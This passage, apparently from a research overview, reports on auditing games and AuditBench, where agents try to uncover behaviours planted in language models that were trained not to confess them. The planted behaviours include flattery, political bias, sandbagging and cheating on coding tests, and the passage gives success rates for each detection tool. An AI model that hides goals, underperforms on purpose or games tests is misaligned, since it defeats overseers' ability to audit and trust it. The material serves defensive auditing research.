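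Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The target had learned about the study in training, and the autoencoder could detect that knowledge because the target recalled it into its hidden states while answering.

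Even the best-equipped agents lost at least 85% of these games, even though the researchers had help that a real auditor would lack. They trained the autoencoder for a layer where earlier work had found reward-model biases. Autoencoders for a later layer produced descriptions of individual habits but never of reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules had undervalued it.

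Searching the training data was a better method when the agents looked in the right place. Agents that could search only the pretraining data found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder was close to a distraction. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the cause to be in later training stages and mostly looked there.

Other games test whether auditors can detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. AISI tried ten detection methods in one such game in December 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models' text alone wasn't enough to identify the sandbagging models.

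### AuditBench

Testing on a single model can't show which auditing tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained one version for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting the behaviour (example conversations or synthetic documents about it), and two methods of training the model not to confess.

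The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. This standard is generous, since a real auditor would have to work out which of the ten to believe.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of plain text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
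| Messages that the target writes as if it were the user, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Replies whose opening words the auditor chooses, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools put the target model in unusual positions where its training not to confess may not apply, and they don't read its hidden states or weights. Without a second model to write varied prompts, they were no better than ordinary chat.

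Having the target write the user's messages can also help an auditor find a rare trigger without relying on chance. The model that praised only Anthropic's researchers began to invent users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test. The agent found the selective praise in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely found it through ordinary chat.

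Tools that read hidden states raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and on simple examples of not confessing, but made results slightly worse on models that had the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but in one case they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16 by revealing features about AI regulation. Two of the text-based tools reached 15 out of 16 in the same case.

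Good evidence often failed to help the agent. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have used plain-text continuation, it never did. Steering towards honesty made the target report faults it didn't have, and the agent then wasted time on them. In another case, sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of programming contests, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour of cheating on coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

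This complicates an earlier study, *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* (Cywiński et al., 2025), which compared how well different tools could draw secrets out of models, but in fixed tests without an agent. A tool can do well in such a test and still add little to a full investigation. The gap may shrink with better auditors than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

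How researchers plant a behaviour greatly affects how easy it is to find. Averaged over all the tools, the AuditBench agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The easiest models had been trained on documents that described the behaviour. A behaviour that arises naturally may not be described in the training data.

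Planted behaviours are probably easier to find for other reasons too. They come from a short, narrow round of training, which tends to change a small and readable part of a model's representations. A behaviour that developed gradually over months of varied training could be spread more widely. But the researchers trained their models not to confess, and a model with a natural behaviour might not resist questioning. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their groups of models is most like a future commercial model, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds of models.

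Problems that nobody planted provide a check on auditing tools, although there are few such cases. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Natural language autoencoders showed the model representing the user as a speaker of that language long before it switched, sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. They searched the data and found such examples, which confirmed the explanation. But the researchers already knew from the strange replies that something was wrong, so the case doesn't show whether the same tools would find a behaviour that leaves no visible sign.
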